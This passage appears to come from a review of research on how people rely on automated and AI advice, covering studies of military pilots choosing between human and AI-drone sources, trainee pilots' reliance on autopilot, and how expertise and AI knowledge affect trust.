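Cadets are still training to be officers, and nothing suggests that these cadets had identified aircraft for a living. The study is good evidence that two groups of young people can respond differently to the same wrong advice, but it can't show how an officer with 20 years' service would respond.

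### A human controller or an AI drone

Professionals often have to choose between two sources of help rather than between an aid and their own judgement. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, studied this choice with 37 French military student pilots and 37 operational pilots and navigators. In an imagined attack near friendly troops, participants saw two satellite images of possible targets, one from a human controller on the ground and one from an autonomous drone with AI. The screen displayed a reliability of 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% for each source, and participants had five seconds to choose.

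| Source with the higher stated reliability | Student pilots who chose the human's image | Operational aircrew who chose the human's image | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76% | 89% | *p* = 0.03 |
| Neither (equal) | 60% | 71% | *p* = 0.08 |
| AI | 37% | 28% | *p* = 0.25 |

The percentages are averages of each participant's choices. The researchers had expected older and more experienced aircrew to prefer the AI when reliability was equal, but these aircrew preferred the human. The paper's abstract describes this preference as stronger among the experts than among the students, but the difference was not statistically significant.

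A better-supported finding is that the experts paid more attention to the stated reliabilities than the students did. In trials where the two sources differed, the experts chose the more reliable one about 80% of the time on average, and the students about 70%, a significant difference. These trials included some in which the AI was the more reliable source, so the experts in this experiment were not simply more hostile to AI.

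The operational aircrew also had real experience of these missions, in which human controllers guide pilots to targets, whereas the drone belonged to a future combat system. Their preference for the human may come from familiarity with human controllers rather than from knowledge of flying. It may also come from age, since every student was under 29 and every expert was 29 or older.

Marchand and colleagues conclude that there was no automation bias, but they use the term to mean a preference for an automated source over a human one. Both images matched the description of the target, so participants had no evidence that could show a source was wrong. The experiment measured which source participants believed and did not test whether they failed to check it.

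Earlier studies of the same kind of choice also suggest that results depend on who takes part. In a 2012 experiment at an air base, participants averaged 36 years old and chose the automated source more often as the risk rose. The 126 political science students in Pearson (2016), an online study, averaged 19 and showed no clear preference. Marchand and colleagues, who compared the two studies, suggested that age and experience explained the difference, but the prediction they based on this explanation failed.

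### Knowledge of the work and knowledge of the automation

Domain experts seem to rely less on advice mainly because they have their own judgement to defend. The national-security professionals discounted even human advice, and in Sanchez's experiment, people with experience of farm vehicles relied less on an obstacle alarm. Expertise need not lower trust itself, since airport screeners and students gave an aid similar trust ratings.

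What people learn about a particular aid can raise or lower their trust in it. Steady success gives them reason to trust it, and the Berlin students who had seen a failure checked more afterwards. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was labelled as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) as when it was labelled as still being tested (4.6%), but the label made no difference to the public. The adviser labelled as well tested was no more accurate, though paying attention to such information would normally be sensible.

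The Army aviators used automation equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. This doesn't necessarily mean they ignored reliability, because Ranes and colleagues varied it partly by changing how quickly the automation responded, which the aviators may not have noticed in five minutes.

A person can understand how AI works in general without knowing how often a particular system fails. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the public sample that Kahn and colleagues later used. Over-reliance varied unevenly with people's background in AI. Kahn and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject become overconfident. On this view, a short course on AI could make a professional more likely to follow bad advice, while longer training would make it less likely.

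There is little evidence for the well-informed end of this pattern. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. The researchers also counted familiarity with AI and experience of using it as part of a person's background. In the later comparison with cadets, background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Logg and colleagues found that people who felt more certain they knew what an algorithm is gave less weight to advice from both algorithms and people. This seems to reflect general self-confidence more than an informed view of algorithms.

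Researchers could separate domain expertise from knowledge of an aid by recruiting both pilots and students and giving a random half of each group many practice trials with the aid, including some in which it fails. Measuring trust, self-confidence and use before and after practice would show whether learning about the aid changes pilots and students in the same way. Researchers couldn't assign flying experience at random, but they would at least know that the pilots' advantage didn't come from having used the aid before.

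### Imagined choices and choices at work

Most of these studies leave out the consequences that professionals face. Marchand and colleagues describe their scenario as high-risk, but choosing the wrong image put no friendly troops in danger. The national-security professionals could win an iPad in a raffle, with better odds for more accurate forecasts. A raffle can't show whether an analyst whose forecast goes to a minister would rely on an algorithm to share the blame or avoid it because she would have to explain its mistakes.

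In most of these experiments, participants could only accept the advice or keep their own answer. At work, an officer who doubted an AI's identification of an aircraft could ask for another image, call a colleague or wait. The officer might follow wrong advice less often than in a survey because there were more ways to check it, or more often because other duties left no time to check. A 12-minute survey also can't reproduce the effects of a year of daily use, when people would learn how often the system fails or stop checking it.

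Interviews can cover a whole period of training, but they depend on what people notice and remember. Bender and Hayden (2025), in *Investigating Young Pilots' Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation*, interviewed seven trainee pilots and four flight instructors at a US university, aged between 19 and 27. The trainees felt ready to take over manually when necessary, and six of the seven said they would disconnect the automation if they had difficulty with it. The instructors said that students relied on automation too much and that some students thought they could sit back once it was on.

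Both accounts could be true, because a trainee may be willing to disconnect the automation when he notices a problem but still watch it too little to notice one. The trainees may also overestimate their readiness, or the instructors may remember careless students better than careful ones. The study included no highly experienced pilots, so it can't show whether trainees' confidence is more or less justified than that of airline captains.

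Comparing professionals' answers with records of their work would help settle such questions. An airline could ask pilots how much they trust the autopilot and how confident they are in flying by hand, then use flight data to see when they switch the autopilot off. To find out whether pilots monitor the autopilot while it is on, researchers would still need simulator sessions in which it fails.
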